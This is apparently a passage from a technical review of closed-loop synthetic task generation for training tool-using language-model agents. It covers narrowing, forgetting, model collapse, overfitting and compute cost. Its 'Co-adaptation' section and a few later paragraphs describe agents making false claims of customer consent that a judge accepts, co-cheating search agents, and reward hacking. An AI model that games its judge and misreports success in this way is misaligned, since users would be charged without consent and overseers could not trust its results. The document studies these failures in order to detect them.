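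Most of the narrowing happened between the first and second iterations. Average agreement among the 8-billion-parameter learner's answers rose from 0.71 to 0.92, which means the questions had become too easy. The number of distinct question types also stopped growing. Measures of repeated wording and of novelty stayed flat throughout. Waiting for benchmark scores to fall would have delayed a response by at least two iterations.

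Narrowing is probably not the only cause of R-Zero's decline. In all of Dineen and colleagues' runs, with or without vocabulary dropout, the share of questions with correct answers fell from 56–81 percent in the first iteration to 32–39 percent in the last.

Reinforcement learning pushes a generator toward fewer kinds of output, because it keeps raising the probability of whatever earned a reward. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, measured this in Absolute Zero, a method in which one model both writes and solves programming tasks. They used entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens a model writes, where p is the probability it gave each token. A model that always writes the same thing has an entropy near zero. Entropy fell during training, but it stayed higher in a 3-billion-parameter model whose generator role received no updates.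 They think the likely reason is that updating both roles doubles the pressure on the shared weights. However, a frozen generator can end up writing tasks that are too easy, as SCOPE's did.

These three studies concern mathematics and code. The best evidence on tool use comes from EvoSyn, by Yang, Ping and colleagues, where feedback made the tasks more varied. EvoSyn reduces each trace to a pattern of reads, writes, calculations and transfers, and merges consecutive actions of the same kind. A rebooking with two searches, a calculation, a cancellation and a payment becomes read–calculate–write. The diversity of these patterns is scored from 0 to 1. After three rounds on CAR-Bench, the data scored 0.750 without feedback and 0.938 with it. On the airline tasks, data from the full system scored 0.769, while data from a single agent doing all the roles scored 0.077.

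The paper defines this score using entropy, which would also reflect how evenly the tasks are spread across patterns. But the reported scores look like simple counts of patterns, because all the airline scores are multiples of 1/13, and 0.750 and 0.938 match 12/16 and 15/16. On that reading, the full system produced 10 of 13 patterns and the single agent 1 of 13. Such a count can be high even if most tasks still follow one pattern.

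The number of different tool-call sequences also supports the finding. After three rounds, EvoSyn's CAR-Bench data contained 952, compared with 415 without feedback. With equal numbers of examples, EvoSyn still had about 550. On the airline tasks, again with equal numbers of examples, it had 79, compared with 36 without feedback. Some of this increase follows directly from EvoSyn's revisions, because tasks that require more reads have longer traces, and longer traces can differ in more ways.

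The division of work between components also affects variety. When one component both chose the task type and planned the task, 93.6 percent of the airline data was flight changes, and two of the six task families were missing. When a separate Designer allocated the budget, the largest family made up 23.4 percent. The paper also reports 93.6 percent for the full system's first round, so either that round ran without a Designer or the Designer made little difference until it had feedback.

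A drop in the number of distinct tool-call sequences per thousand accepted tasks would be a useful warning sign. The developer should compare new tasks with those from every earlier round, because a generator that cycles between a few types of task can look varied within each batch.

### Forgetting, and errors that build up

New training data can weaken skills that the learner already had. Training on generated data can also introduce small errors that grow from round to round, a problem known as model collapse. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) summarize its history in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose the rare parts of the original data. The same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error can stay bounded if developers keep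 the original data and add the synthetic data to it.

A small calculation shows why keeping the old data helps. Suppose a generator should write fares that average 200 euros. In each round, it estimates the average from its data and writes 100 new fares around that estimate. If individual fares have a standard deviation of 50 euros, each batch introduces an error of about 50/√100 = 5 euros. After t rounds, the typical error in the estimate is

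```
Replace old fares      5 × √t
Keep all fares         5 × √(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/t²)
```

When the generator keeps all fares, the batch from round t makes up only 1/t of the data, so its error counts for 1/t as much. After ten rounds, the error is about 16 euros if each batch replaces the last and about 6 euros if the batches accumulate. Over more rounds, the error grows without limit if batches are replaced but never exceeds 6.5 euros if they accumulate.

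*Context Collapse* (2026) proves the same contrast for linear regression. If each model trains only on the previous model's data, the test error diverges with probability one, while keeping all the data prevents this, also with probability one. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) reports that GPT-2, an early language model, collapsed when each new model trained only on documents from the last one, but improved when fresh real documents were added in every round. These results leave open how little real data is enough. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies the harder case where nobody can tell the new real samples from the generated ones, and derives a criterion for avoiding collapse in a simple Gaussian model.

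These results are a reason to keep old tasks, but they mostly concern models that imitate unfiltered output, so they don't show that a tool-use loop will collapse. A tool-use loop gets outside information in every round, because the environment executes the calls and the checker rejects traces that fail.

Even accumulated data can have uneven effects. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on accumulated synthetic data for grade-school math, the model improved at skills that were already strong, such as problems about money, and got worse at weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. They argue that a generator without guidance mostly produces tasks the model already does well. Their method, KITE, estimates how well the model has mastered each skill from its pattern of right and wrong answers, then generates tasks for the weakest skills. It also retrains from the same base model in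 every round, on all the data so far, so damage from one round can't carry over in the weights. A 4-billion-parameter model's average on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 71.1 to 72.9 percent with KITE and to 71.5 with Self-Instruct. The gains are small, but they suggest that feedback, which can cause problems of its own, can also counteract degradation.

R-Diverse tests forgetting more directly. It draws 30 percent of the learner's training questions from earlier iterations, and removing these lowered performance by 1.4 points. When they were included, the fifth-iteration learner solved 60.5 percent of a sample of the first iteration's questions, compared with 55.0 percent for the first-iteration learner. It had improved on the old questions even though the new ones were harder.

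A developer can run the same check by saving a sample of tasks from every round and retesting the learner on each sample separately, because an overall average can hide a decline on one type of task. If the learner's solve rate rises from 30 to 60 percent on fare differences and falls from 90 to 75 percent on refunds, the average still rises from 60 to 67.5 percent.

Accumulating tasks from every round also slows the loop's response to new weaknesses, because after five rounds of equal size, the newest tasks make up only a fifth of the data. Broken tasks from the first round stay in the dataset unless someone rechecks them. Replaying a fixed share of old tasks, as R-Diverse does, keeps the share of new tasks from shrinking.

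### Co-adaptation: when a cheated rollout reads as mastery

In a closed loop, a judge's mistakes also affect which tasks the generator writes next. If t is the true success rate and the judge wrongly passes a share f of the failed rollouts, the measured solve rate is

p = t + (1 − t) f

Suppose the learner gets the customer's consent before charging in only 20 percent of rollouts, and that rate never improves. Training instead reinforces the learner's false claims that the customer consented, and the judge accepts more and more of them.

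| | Early round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Share of failures that the judge passes | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Measured solve rate p | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Generator's reward, 1 − 2\|p − 0.5\| | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Budget weight, p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.04 |

By the later round, the loop produces almost no tasks that require consent, because the agent's cheated successes count as mastery. If the agent had failed honestly, it would have been given more practice. The generator may instead move on to harder tasks that assume the missing skill.

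*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) measured how false agreement develops. One 4-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs and predicted what they would print. In some runs, the reward for a prediction was the share of the model's 16 predictions for that program that matched it. In others, the reward was based on the program's real output. A gate admitted a program to training only if it ran successfully and printed the same output on two runs.

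Without the gate, the learner rewarded for agreement reached almost perfect agreement within about 200 steps, but its accuracy fell from about 14 percent to below 1 percent. With the gate, the same reward raised its accuracy to 67 percent. Ambiguous programs earned especially high rewards because nothing stopped the learner's answers from converging on an arbitrary output.

Without the gate, rewarding the real output did not prevent collapse. Many of the admitted programs could give different outputs from run to run, so the reward carried little information. In a small artificial language where every program has exactly one output, learners given this reward stayed near their starting accuracy.

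Giving the real outputs only to the generator sped up the collapse when the learner was still rewarded for agreement and there was no gate. Pu and colleagues suggest that this generator's clean, well-structured programs made it easier for the learner to settle on a shared answer. Giving the generator better information therefore doesn't help if the learner's reward doesn't depend on whether its answers are correct.

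The earliest warning sign was the gap between the learner's reward and its accuracy on the training tasks. When the gate let through 5 percent of the programs that should have failed, this gap grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out tasks fell only from 67.4 to 66.8 percent. When the gate let through 40 percent, accuracy at predicting outputs was 0.4 percent, but an average that included other kinds of test was still slightly higher than before training.

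The exact thresholds are uncertain because results may vary considerably between runs. The 5 percent leak did almost no harm when it was present from the start. In another run, where it began after 150 clean steps, accuracy at step 500 was 48 percent, compared with 69 percent without a leak.

For tool-using agents, the equivalent of this gate is checking that each task has a definite correct outcome. Such checks would remove a request to return "one of" three orders, but they wouldn't stop a judge from accepting a false claim of consent. To catch that error, the developer needs a checker or a person to score a sample of rollouts independently of the loop.

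The closest evidence from tool use concerns search agents. *False Frontiers* (2026) describes "co-cheating" in self-evolving search agents and uses false agreement as a diagnostic, though it notes that this alone doesn't prove exploitation. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) found that a task generator learned to exploit a frozen judge. Retraining the judge on the loop's own data or on real data greatly reduced the problem.

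Two studies of rubrics also support updating the evaluator. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), an updated rubric writer produced a better learner than its previous version did on all four benchmarks. In *EvoLM* (2026), training the rubric writer and the learner together worked better than training one after the other. A learner makes new kinds of mistakes as it changes, and an old rubric may not cover them.

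But if the rubric writer learns from the current learner, it can also absorb the learner's habits, and a score of 0.8 may no longer mean what it meant two rounds ago. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing the loop's scores with those of a fixed judge or with held-out human ratings. If the two rankings of the same traces diverge over time, the developer should regenerate the rubric or have people audit it. *EvoRubric* (2026) keeps the basic criteria, the grader and the model that vets new criteria fixed during training, and changes only the additional criteria. This seems a sensible compromise, because the fixed parts preserve a standard for comparing rounds.

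The order in which a loop presents tasks may also affect when reward hacking starts. *SimHack* (2026) used simulations to predict when it would begin under eight orderings of coding tasks. The orderings chosen from these predictions consistently delayed hacking in real training. A generator that selects tasks only for difficulty does not account for this risk.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, traces self-confirming loops, model collapse and loss of diversity to weak evaluation. This fits the evidence on co-adaptation well but explains narrowing less completely. A checker can confirm that each task is correct without detecting that the tasks are all alike. For example, EvoSyn's airline tasks passed an execution check with full reward, but nearly all of them were flight changes.

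### Over-fitting to the diagnostic set

Each round uses the diagnostic set to decide what to generate, so information about its tasks reaches the training data. If three of the hardest diagnostic tasks involve vouchers, the next batch may contain hundreds of voucher tasks, even if few real customers use vouchers. The learner's diagnostic score then rises faster than its performance on new tasks.

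Choosing the revision with the highest measured success rate adds a further bias. With 100 diagnostic tasks and a true success rate of 60 percent, the measured rate has a standard error of 4.9 points. If a developer tries ten equally good revisions, the highest-scoring one will appear, on average, about 7.5 points better than it is. To avoid this bias, Dineen and colleagues report results from the final iteration rather than picking the best one afterward.

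Yang, Ping and colleagues prevent the most obvious leak, from the test set into training. According to their appendix, EvoSyn's diagnostic set and the official test set are disjoint, and test labels never influence generation or training. The appendix also says that they sample diagnostic examples from each round's generated tasks and add them to the earlier ones. Because the diagnostic set changes each round, the loop should over-fit less to individual tasks.

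A set drawn from generated tasks can reveal weaknesses only in the kinds of task the generator already writes. A random sample of 100 tasks from the first airline round would include about six that were not flight changes. A serious weakness in cancellations could easily go unnoticed, and there would then be little reason to add more cancellation tasks in the next round. Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare because the mix of tasks changes.

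A better arrangement would combine a changing set of tasks for steering the generator with a fixed set from another source, such as real customer requests. The developer would test the learner on the fixed set but withhold the detailed results from the generator. If the steering score rises by 15 points and the fixed score by 5, much of the apparent progress doesn't carry over to the fixed set. The fixed set also gradually loses its value if the developer uses it to choose among many revisions, so a final test needs tasks that nobody has used before.

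### Over-fitting to the simulator

Separate test tasks don't protect against habits that work only in the simulator. EvoSyn's training and test tasks share the same tools and airline rules, and Claude Opus 4.5 plays the customer in both. A learner that adapts to this simulated customer would score higher on the benchmark without necessarily serving people better. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) cites work by Seshadri and colleagues that found simulated users to be unreliable substitutes for humans when evaluating agents.

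Simulated tools can cause the same problem. If the airline's simulator returns "Invalid request" for every failed payment, and a second attempt usually succeeds, the learner may start retrying every failed payment. The real payment service returns different codes for an expired card and a pending charge, and retrying while a charge is pending could charge the customer twice.

*MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with real ones on 50 authentic traces from Lark, a workplace app, half of them successful and half failed. Both versions started with the same data, so a missing user or document couldn't cause a difference. Simulators based only on the tools' documentation returned generic errors. Those built from recordings of the tools' behavior reproduced the specific codes and formats, and their responses were about three times as similar to the real ones. The comparison covered 14 tools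 from one product and did not test whether a learner trained on the simulator can use the real tools.

Evidence of that kind is scarce. SynthTools' gains on benchmarks built on real services suggest that some skills carry over. But SynthTools is a static recipe, so it can't show what happens when the same simulator guides several rounds of generation. EvoSyn and CoEvolve run for many rounds or updates, but they report results in simulated environments.

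A loop that looks for failures can produce more tasks affected by simulator errors, just as it can produce more broken tasks. The learner then gets extra practice at working around a fault that the real tool doesn't have. Using one model to simulate many tools, as *GTM* (2025) proposes, would make it cheaper to train across different services, but the same fault could then appear in all of them.

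*AgentRobustBench* (2026) points out that existing tool-use benchmarks mainly test clean conditions, with well-formed requests, stable tool descriptions and predictable responses. It addresses this with domain randomization, a robotics technique that varies training conditions so that a learner can't depend on one version of them. For the airline, this could mean rewording tool descriptions, adding typos to requests and making some searches time out. The variations must preserve the rules and correct outcomes, or they will create broken tasks.

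Randomization helps only with differences that the developer thinks of. A more direct check is to replay a sample of the learner's calls from each round on the real tools, or on a test copy of them, and measure the share of responses that differ from the simulator's in a way that matters. If that share rises, the learner is moving toward the least accurate parts of the simulator.

### Which failures a static recipe shares

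A static recipe can have most of these problems in some form, but it lacks the feedback that can make them grow.

| Failure | In a static recipe | What a closed loop adds |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | The dataset may cover few task types from the start | Rewards or diagnoses can concentrate later batches further |
| Forgetting | Training can weaken skills that the dataset omits | Each new batch can displace skills from earlier rounds |
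| Accumulating errors | Possible if the generator learns from its own output | The learner's errors can also shape later tasks |
| Over-fitting to diagnostic tasks | Possible if the developer compares many recipes on the same tasks | Failures on those tasks directly determine new training data |
| Over-fitting to the simulator | Possible whenever training uses a simulator | The search for failures can concentrate on simulator errors |
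| Co-adaptation | The learner can game the judge on fixed tasks | False successes can remove the tasks that would expose them |

The last failure can occur in full only in a closed loop, where the learner's scores change the tasks. With a static recipe, the learner may still pretend to have asked for consent, but the tasks that require consent stay in the dataset and can provide the missing practice once the developer repairs the judge. In a closed loop, the developer also has to find out which tasks the generator stopped writing while the judge was wrong.

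## What comparisons with fixed datasets show

A closed loop takes more resources than a static recipe and can fail in more ways, so it is worth using only if it produces a better agent. Most papers on closed loops compare their method with training on fixed data, but few of these comparisons isolate the effect of the feedback.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose the airline trains one agent on 1,000 fixed tasks written by a small model, and another on 3,000 tasks from a closed loop run by a large model. The second agent solves 15 percentage points more test tasks. The feedback may have caused all of that difference or none of it. To find out, the developer would have to keep five things equal:

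- the models that write the tasks and provide the teacher's traces
- the number of training tasks
- the compute used for training
- the rollouts and other model calls used to create the tasks
- the test, which should consist of tasks that the loop never consulted

A comparison usually can't match both the number of tasks and the cost of creating them. If a loop makes 40 attempts at each task and a static recipe makes none, the static recipe could produce a much larger dataset for the same money. Comparing datasets of equal size shows which tasks are better to train on, while comparing datasets of equal cost shows which method to choose.

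| Comparison | Generator | Training tasks | Training compute | Cost of creating tasks | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoEvolve: feedback or random exploration | Same | Not stated | Same number of steps | Not stated | Separate, but also used to compare settings |
| EvoSyn: closed or static rounds | Same | 1,996 or 1,287 | Higher for the loop | Same number of drafts, plus diagnosis for the loop | Separate |
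| Autodata: loop or single pass | Same in two of three experiments | Same | Same | Much higher for the loop | Separate, with one exception |
| GenEnv: loop or fixed data from Gemini | Different | Different | Comparable | Different | Validation tasks |
| LoopTool: loop or original data only | Same | About 51,000 or 28,000 | Same number of steps | Higher for the loop | Separate |

None of the five is a comparison at equal total cost.

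### How much of the gain comes before feedback

CoEvolve's headline results are average gains of 15.6 to 19.4 points, depending on the learner. These are gains over untrained models. For Qwen3-4B, Yang, Ma and colleagues also give the success rates in between:

| Training | AppWorld (%) | Berkeley benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.67 | 26.50 |
| Fixed synthetic tasks | 28.57 | 58.00 |
| New tasks added by random exploration | 30.36 | 60.50 |
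| New tasks added using feedback | 35.71 | 63.00 |

Averaged over the two benchmarks, the fixed tasks provided 78 percent of the total gain and random exploration another 8 percent. Using feedback to guide the exploration provided the remaining 14 percent, or 5.4 points on AppWorld and 2.5 on the Berkeley benchmark. For an older learner, Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed tasks raised the AppWorld score from 1.2 to 26.8 percent, and the full loop reached 28.0 percent, a difference of two tasks out of 168.

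Much of what a model gains from training on synthetic tasks may be general skill in using tools. After training only on CoEvolve's AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 45.0 percent on the Berkeley benchmark. It improved half as much as it did when trained on Berkeley tasks, although none of the AppWorld tasks targeted its weaknesses on that benchmark.

EvoSyn shows a similar pattern. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the generator, the learner's average success rate on four benchmarks rose from 39.4 to 70.9 percent in the first round, before the generator received any of the learner's results. Later rounds raised it to 77.8 percent. Yang, Ping and colleagues emphasize a lead of 13.3 points over the best competing synthesis method, but the learner was already 6.4 points ahead of that method after the first round, so about half of the lead came from the pipeline before any feedback.

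The experiments on CAR-Bench, the simulated car assistant, help separate the effects of the teacher model, the division of work and the feedback. The untrained learner solved 40.0 percent of the tasks. When a single agent based on Opus 4.5 did all the synthesis work, the trained learner solved 40.6 percent, almost no improvement. Dividing the work between a Designer, a Planner and other roles raised this by about 21 points to 61.3 percent without feedback, and adding feedback raised it by about 11 more, to 72.6 percent.

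The next table compares these results with those of Autodata, where the version without feedback writes each question in a single pass.

| Experiment | Untrained | Without feedback | With feedback | Share of the gain made without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoEvolve, mean of two benchmarks | 21.6 | 45.4 | 49.4 | 86% |
| EvoSyn, airline | 37.3 | 66.0 | 71.3 | 84% |
| EvoSyn, CAR-Bench | 40.0 | 61.3 | 72.6 | 65% |
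| Autodata, computer science, single-pass test | 63.0 | 72.7 | 77.4 | 67% |
| Autodata, computer science, loop-made test | 36.6 | 50.0 | 63.2 | 50% |
| Autodata, legal questions | 28.0 | 37.7 | 44.1 | 60% |

In every row, training without feedback produced at least half of the gain. The rest is large enough to matter if the feedback caused it.

### Feedback or a stronger generator

A developer with a limited budget may have to choose between running a loop and paying for a better generator. Yang, Ma and colleagues tested three models as CoEvolve's generator while training the same 4-billion-parameter learner. These are its scores on the Berkeley benchmark:

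| Generator | Fixed tasks (%) | Closed loop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.0 | 56.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | 54.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen-Max | 58.0 | 63.0 |

Feedback added 3.5 to 5.5 points, depending on the generator. This is one of the fairest comparisons available because the generator is the same within each row. But replacing the weakest generator with the strongest added 5 points without feedback, and fixed tasks from the strongest generator produced a better learner than a closed loop using the weakest.

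EvoSyn's results also suggest that the choice of generator can matter as much as the feedback loop. One round of data from Opus 4.5, with no feedback, gave an average of 70.9 percent. The complete loop reached 61.2 percent with Qwen3-30B as the generator and 71.6 percent with Qwen3-235B. A developer who can make only one improvement might do better to use a stronger generator than to add the loop, though the two can be combined.

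GenEnv seems to show the opposite. Its generator has only 7 billion parameters, yet its learner scored 0.458 on the Berkeley validation tasks, compared with 0.438 for a learner trained on fixed data from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Guo and colleagues say that GenEnv achieved this with 3.3 times less synthetic data, but that figure compares the size of the original training set with that of Gemini's expanded version. It leaves out the new tasks that GenEnv's generator wrote in each of the ten training epochs. The comparison therefore shows that a small generator can compete with a large one, but it provides little evidence about data efficiency.

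The researchers also report that GenEnv outperformed a fixed set of tasks that its own generator wrote in advance. This is a better test of the method, because the advantage can't come from a stronger model. The comparison still combines two changes, since GenEnv writes new tasks during training and adjusts their difficulty. Comparing GenEnv with a version whose generator is untrained isolates the effect of adjusting difficulty, and GenEnv beat that version by 12.3 percent.

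### Feedback or more data

EvoSyn provides the most direct comparison over several rounds. On CAR-Bench, both versions began with the same first-round data:

| Data used | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static rounds | 60.7% | 62.7% | 61.3% |
| Closed rounds | 60.7% | 65.5% | 72.6% |

The two versions had the same budget for drafts, but the loop ended with 1,996 verified examples and the static version with 1,287. Both trained for six epochs, so the loop's learner received 55 percent more training. This difference may explain some of the loop's advantage, but two more rounds of static data barely changed the score, which suggests that it doesn't explain all of it.

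Yang, Ping and colleagues drew a sample of 1,287 examples from the loop's data to compare the variety of the two datasets, but they don't report training a learner on it, which would have tested this directly. A score near 72.6 percent would show that the loop's examples were better, while a score near 61.3 percent would suggest that the extra examples mattered most.

Other figures in the paper make the size of the effect uncertain. A separate table lists CAR-Bench gains of 2.0 points for the second round and 12.0 for the third, while the scores above imply gains of 4.8 and 7.1. The paper also describes two versions that freeze the initial plan for what to generate. One scored 48.7 percent on CAR-Bench, 24 points below the loop, and the other, shown above, scored 61.3 percent, 11 points below. The 11-point difference is more credible because the loop and that version share a first round.

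CoEvolve's fixed version is a fairly weak baseline. It trains on 100 tasks for 120 steps with a batch size of 32, so if each batch contains 32 tasks, the learner practices every task about 38 times. On AppWorld, its score rose to 29 percent and then fell to 23, which looks like overfitting. The published comparison uses the 29 percent figure, which favors the fixed version, but any supply of new tasks might have prevented the decline. Random exploration is therefore a better baseline for judging the effect of the feedback.

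Methods that reuse the learner's own attempts can also help. Yang, Ma and colleagues compared CoEvolve with ReST, which trains a model on its own filtered outputs. ReST reached 32.7 percent on AppWorld, better than random exploration and 3 points below CoEvolve. On the Berkeley benchmark it reached 52.0 percent, worse than training with GRPO on the fixed tasks. A curriculum came within 2 points of CoEvolve in a simulated online shop but was 8.5 points behind on the Berkeley benchmark. No simple alternative did well in all four environments tested, and CoEvolve scored highest in each.

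LoopTool controls the amount of training more carefully. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on only the original data, for as many steps as the loop's model. It improved much less than the loop's model, stopped improving by the second round and got worse after the third. The original pool contained about 28,000 examples and the loop added nearly 23,000 new ones over its later rounds, so the model without them also trained on less varied data.

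The model trained with LoopTool reached 74.3 percent after the third round. As in the second round, label correction contributed more than the new tasks. The model reached 72.6 percent without label correction, and 73.4 percent when the loop repeated failed examples instead of writing new variants. A developer could also correct labels in a static dataset, for example by having several models answer each question and reviewing the disagreements, so only part of LoopTool's lead is evidence for generating tasks from the learner's failures.

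### Equal numbers of questions

All three Autodata experiments use the same number of training questions from the loop as from the single-pass version. The computer science and law experiments also use the same generator for both. In computer science, Kulikov and colleagues used 1,300 questions from each and applied the same final quality check. The learner trained on the loop's questions did better on both tests, including the one made of single-pass questions.

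Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions and rubrics, assigned the rewards during training, and graded the tests. The learner may have become better at getting high grades from Kimi as well as at answering questions. Both versions trained with the same judge, so this bias should raise both scores, but not necessarily by the same amount.

The legal experiment addresses the problem with an outside benchmark, PRBench-Legal, and a second judge. Each version trained on 2,800 questions. With Kimi as judge, the single-pass learner scored 34.3 percent and the loop's learner 39.3. When GPT-5 regraded the same answers, the scores were 37.7 and 44.1. The gap grew from 5.0 to 6.4 points, so Kimi's preferences as a grader can't explain it. By GPT-5's grades, the loop's 4-billion-parameter learner also beat the untrained 397-billion-parameter strong solver, which scored 40.4.

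GPT-5 can't correct for anything that happened while Autodata was writing the questions. The judge that accepted or rejected legal questions had access to statistics on how untrained solvers performed on PRBench, so the loop used the benchmark's results even if it had no access to the test questions. Autodata's questions were also much shorter than the single-pass ones, averaging 900 characters instead of 1,569, and closer in format to PRBench. This resemblance could explain part of the gap between the two learners, and testing both on a second legal benchmark with a different format would show how much.

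The experiment didn't test filtering the single-pass questions by their suitability for GRPO, which would take less compute than repeatedly rewriting them. Autodata's judge rated about 46 percent of the single-pass questions as having medium or high suitability. In a pool of 5,700, that comes to about 2,600 questions, nearly enough for the whole training set. The single-pass learner instead trained on a random sample, in which about 45 percent of the questions would have had low suitability. Filtering would use the learner's results once, to select questions, but not to write new ones. Without that test, it isn't clear how much of the 6.4 points requires repeated rewriting.

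The advantage was much smaller in the science experiment, which used 9,000 questions of each kind. Here the single-pass questions came from an existing collection, Principia, so differences between the generators may also have affected the result. The table shows results on an outside benchmark of 2,113 problems, with eight attempts at each.

| Training questions | Mean accuracy (%) | Problems solved at least once (%) |
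|---|---|---|
| None | 50.43 | 59.54 |
| Single pass | 51.10 | 60.06 |
| Loop | 51.47 | 59.91 |
| Both, 18,000 in total | 51.17 | 59.91 |

The loop's learner had the highest mean accuracy, but the single-pass learner had a slightly higher pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. On physics problems, though, the loop's learner had the higher pass@8, at 79.1 percent compared with 77.3. On the largest group of problems, from the SuperGPQA benchmark, its pass@8 was 65.0 percent, slightly below the untrained model's 65.4. The loop seems to have made the learner more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, without clearly extending the range of problems it could solve.

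Another part of the gain came from finishing more answers within the token limit. The untrained model ran out of its 65,536-token budget on 17.1 percent of benchmark attempts. Single-pass training reduced this share to 6.6 percent, and loop training reduced it to 1.9 percent. On held-out loop questions, the untrained model had failed to finish 55 percent of the answers that went from wrong to right after loop training. Learning to reason more briefly is useful, but a developer might achieve some of this without a loop, for example by penalizing long answers.

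### How much could be chance

If a learner solves a share p of all possible tasks, its score on n randomly chosen test tasks has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

With 50 tasks and a success rate of 70 percent, the standard error of the success rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 points. If two learners near that level had independent results, the gap between them would have to be about 18 points to be twice its own standard error.

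Most of EvoSyn's scores on CAR-Bench are multiples of 1/150, which suggests 50 tasks with three runs each. If so, the standard error of a 70 percent score is 3.7 to 6.5 points, depending on how consistently the learner solves the same tasks. Repeated runs reduce the error from inconsistent performance but don't add new tasks. By the same reasoning, the 11.3-point gap between the closed and static versions is 1.2 to 2.1 standard errors. The static version's rise from 60.7 to 62.7 percent and fall to 61.3 are each equivalent to about one task, so they are not evidence that more static data first helped and then hurt.

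EvoSyn's results are more convincing than the CAR-Bench gap alone because they are consistent. Yang, Ping and colleagues made 20 comparisons between the first and final rounds, using three generators and three sizes of learner. The final round was better every time, and chance is unlikely to explain this. But these comparisons include the effect of the additional data, so they are stronger evidence for running more rounds than for using feedback.

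For CoEvolve, it is possible to do a sharper test, because Yang, Ma and colleagues report how often the closed-loop learner and the fixed-data learner succeeded on the same tasks:

| | AppWorld, 168 tasks | Berkeley benchmark, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Only the closed-loop learner succeeded | 28 | 20 |
| Only the fixed-data learner succeeded | 16 | 10 |

If the learners were equally good, each would win about half of the tasks on which they differ. Splits at least as uneven as 28 to 16 and 20 to 10 would each happen about 10 percent of the time. The combined split is 48 to 26, and one at least that uneven would happen only about 1.5 percent of the time. The closed loop was therefore probably better than the fixed data, although neither benchmark is convincing alone. AppWorld's tasks come in groups of three that share a scenario, so they provide less information than 168 unrelated tasks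 would.

None of this accounts for differences between training runs. The same recipe can produce a somewhat better or worse agent depending on the random order of the tasks and which rollouts are sampled. CoEvolve's results suggest that this noise is substantial. On the Berkeley benchmark, the loop scored 53.0 percent when it started with 50 tasks, 63.0 with 100, 60.0 with 200 and 58.0 with 500. There is no obvious reason why starting with 100 tasks should work so much better than starting with 50 or 200. If the 63.0 was partly luck, the loop's 2.5-point advantage over random exploration could easily disappear in a second run.

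The 2-point gap between GenEnv and the Gemini data is even weaker evidence. If the results are independent, the test would need about 5,000 items for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors.

### What the loop costs

Autodata's loop takes an average of 6.59 rounds to produce an accepted computer-science question. Each round can include three attempts by the weak solver and three by the strong one, so a question takes at most about 40 attempts on average. The earlier estimate of 24 is probably closer, because it accounts for drafts rejected before the strong solver runs.

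These figures leave out attempts on questions that never entered the dataset. The final check cut the accepted questions from 2,800 to 1,300, so the upper limit is about 85 solver attempts for each question in the dataset. Over 7,000 papers also produced no accepted question, and if they used as many rounds as the successful ones, the limit rises to about 300. The generator, the verifying model and the judge add further calls. The single-pass version needs no solver attempts.

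Legal questions took fewer rounds, 4.98 on average, but each round used five attempts by the weak model and three by the strong one, so each accepted question again took about 40 attempts. Kulikov and colleagues trained with eight rollouts per question, which means that creating an accepted legal question took about as many attempts as training on it five times. The strong model, which made three eighths of those attempts, was about a hundred times the learner's size.

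CoEvolve adds much less overhead because it reuses the rollouts from GRPO training. Feedback took about 10 percent of the total time on AppWorld and 13 percent on the Berkeley benchmark. These figures exclude the price of the calls to Qwen3-Max, which explores the environment and writes the tasks. Giving the fixed-data learner 10 percent more training time would probably not have closed the gap on AppWorld, since its score was already falling.

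EvoSyn has to retrain the learner after each round to find its new weaknesses. If each round trains on all the data so far, three equal batches require processing one batch, then two, then three, for a total of six. A developer who generated all three batches in advance would process only three. The loop therefore roughly doubles the fine-tuning compute. It also requires diagnostic rollouts and adds time when the generator is idle.

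A fixed dataset also has to be built only once, however many learners train on it. If Autodata uses 40 attempts on a question and ten teams train on that question, that averages four attempts per team. A loop's finished data can be reused in the same way, but only if data fitted to one learner also suits the others.

### Whether a better fixed set would do as well

The static versions in these papers are mostly the same loop without the feedback. They are the right control for measuring what the feedback adds, but a developer could build a better static recipe with the same budget.

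The strongest evidence for fixed datasets comes from the SynthAPI scaling study, which covered 849 trained models and 458,752 tasks. As budgets grew, the diversity of the tools and databases mattered more than the number of tasks. CoEvolve and EvoSyn don't add this diversity because each works within one environment at a time. They can generate new requests, but the learner keeps using the same tools. Instead of generating a third round of fare-difference tasks, the airline's developer could build simulated service desks for hotels, railways and insurers, each with its own tools and rules. The study examined how to allocate a budget for a fixed dataset, so it doesn't show that such a dataset would beat a closed loop.

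CoEvolve's results with different starting sets suggest that its fixed version could have scored higher with more tasks. On AppWorld, the loop scored 26.8 percent when it began with 50 tasks, 35.1 with 100 and 38.1 with 200. Going from 100 to 200 tasks added 3 points, more than half of what feedback added over random exploration. The larger sets didn't help on the Berkeley benchmark, and Yang, Ma and colleagues don't report how a larger set performs without feedback.

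In Autodata's science experiment, adding 9,000 single-pass questions to the loop's 9,000 slightly lowered mean accuracy. In EvoSyn's static rounds, later batches from an unchanged plan added almost nothing. A larger fixed dataset would probably not match the loop in these cases.

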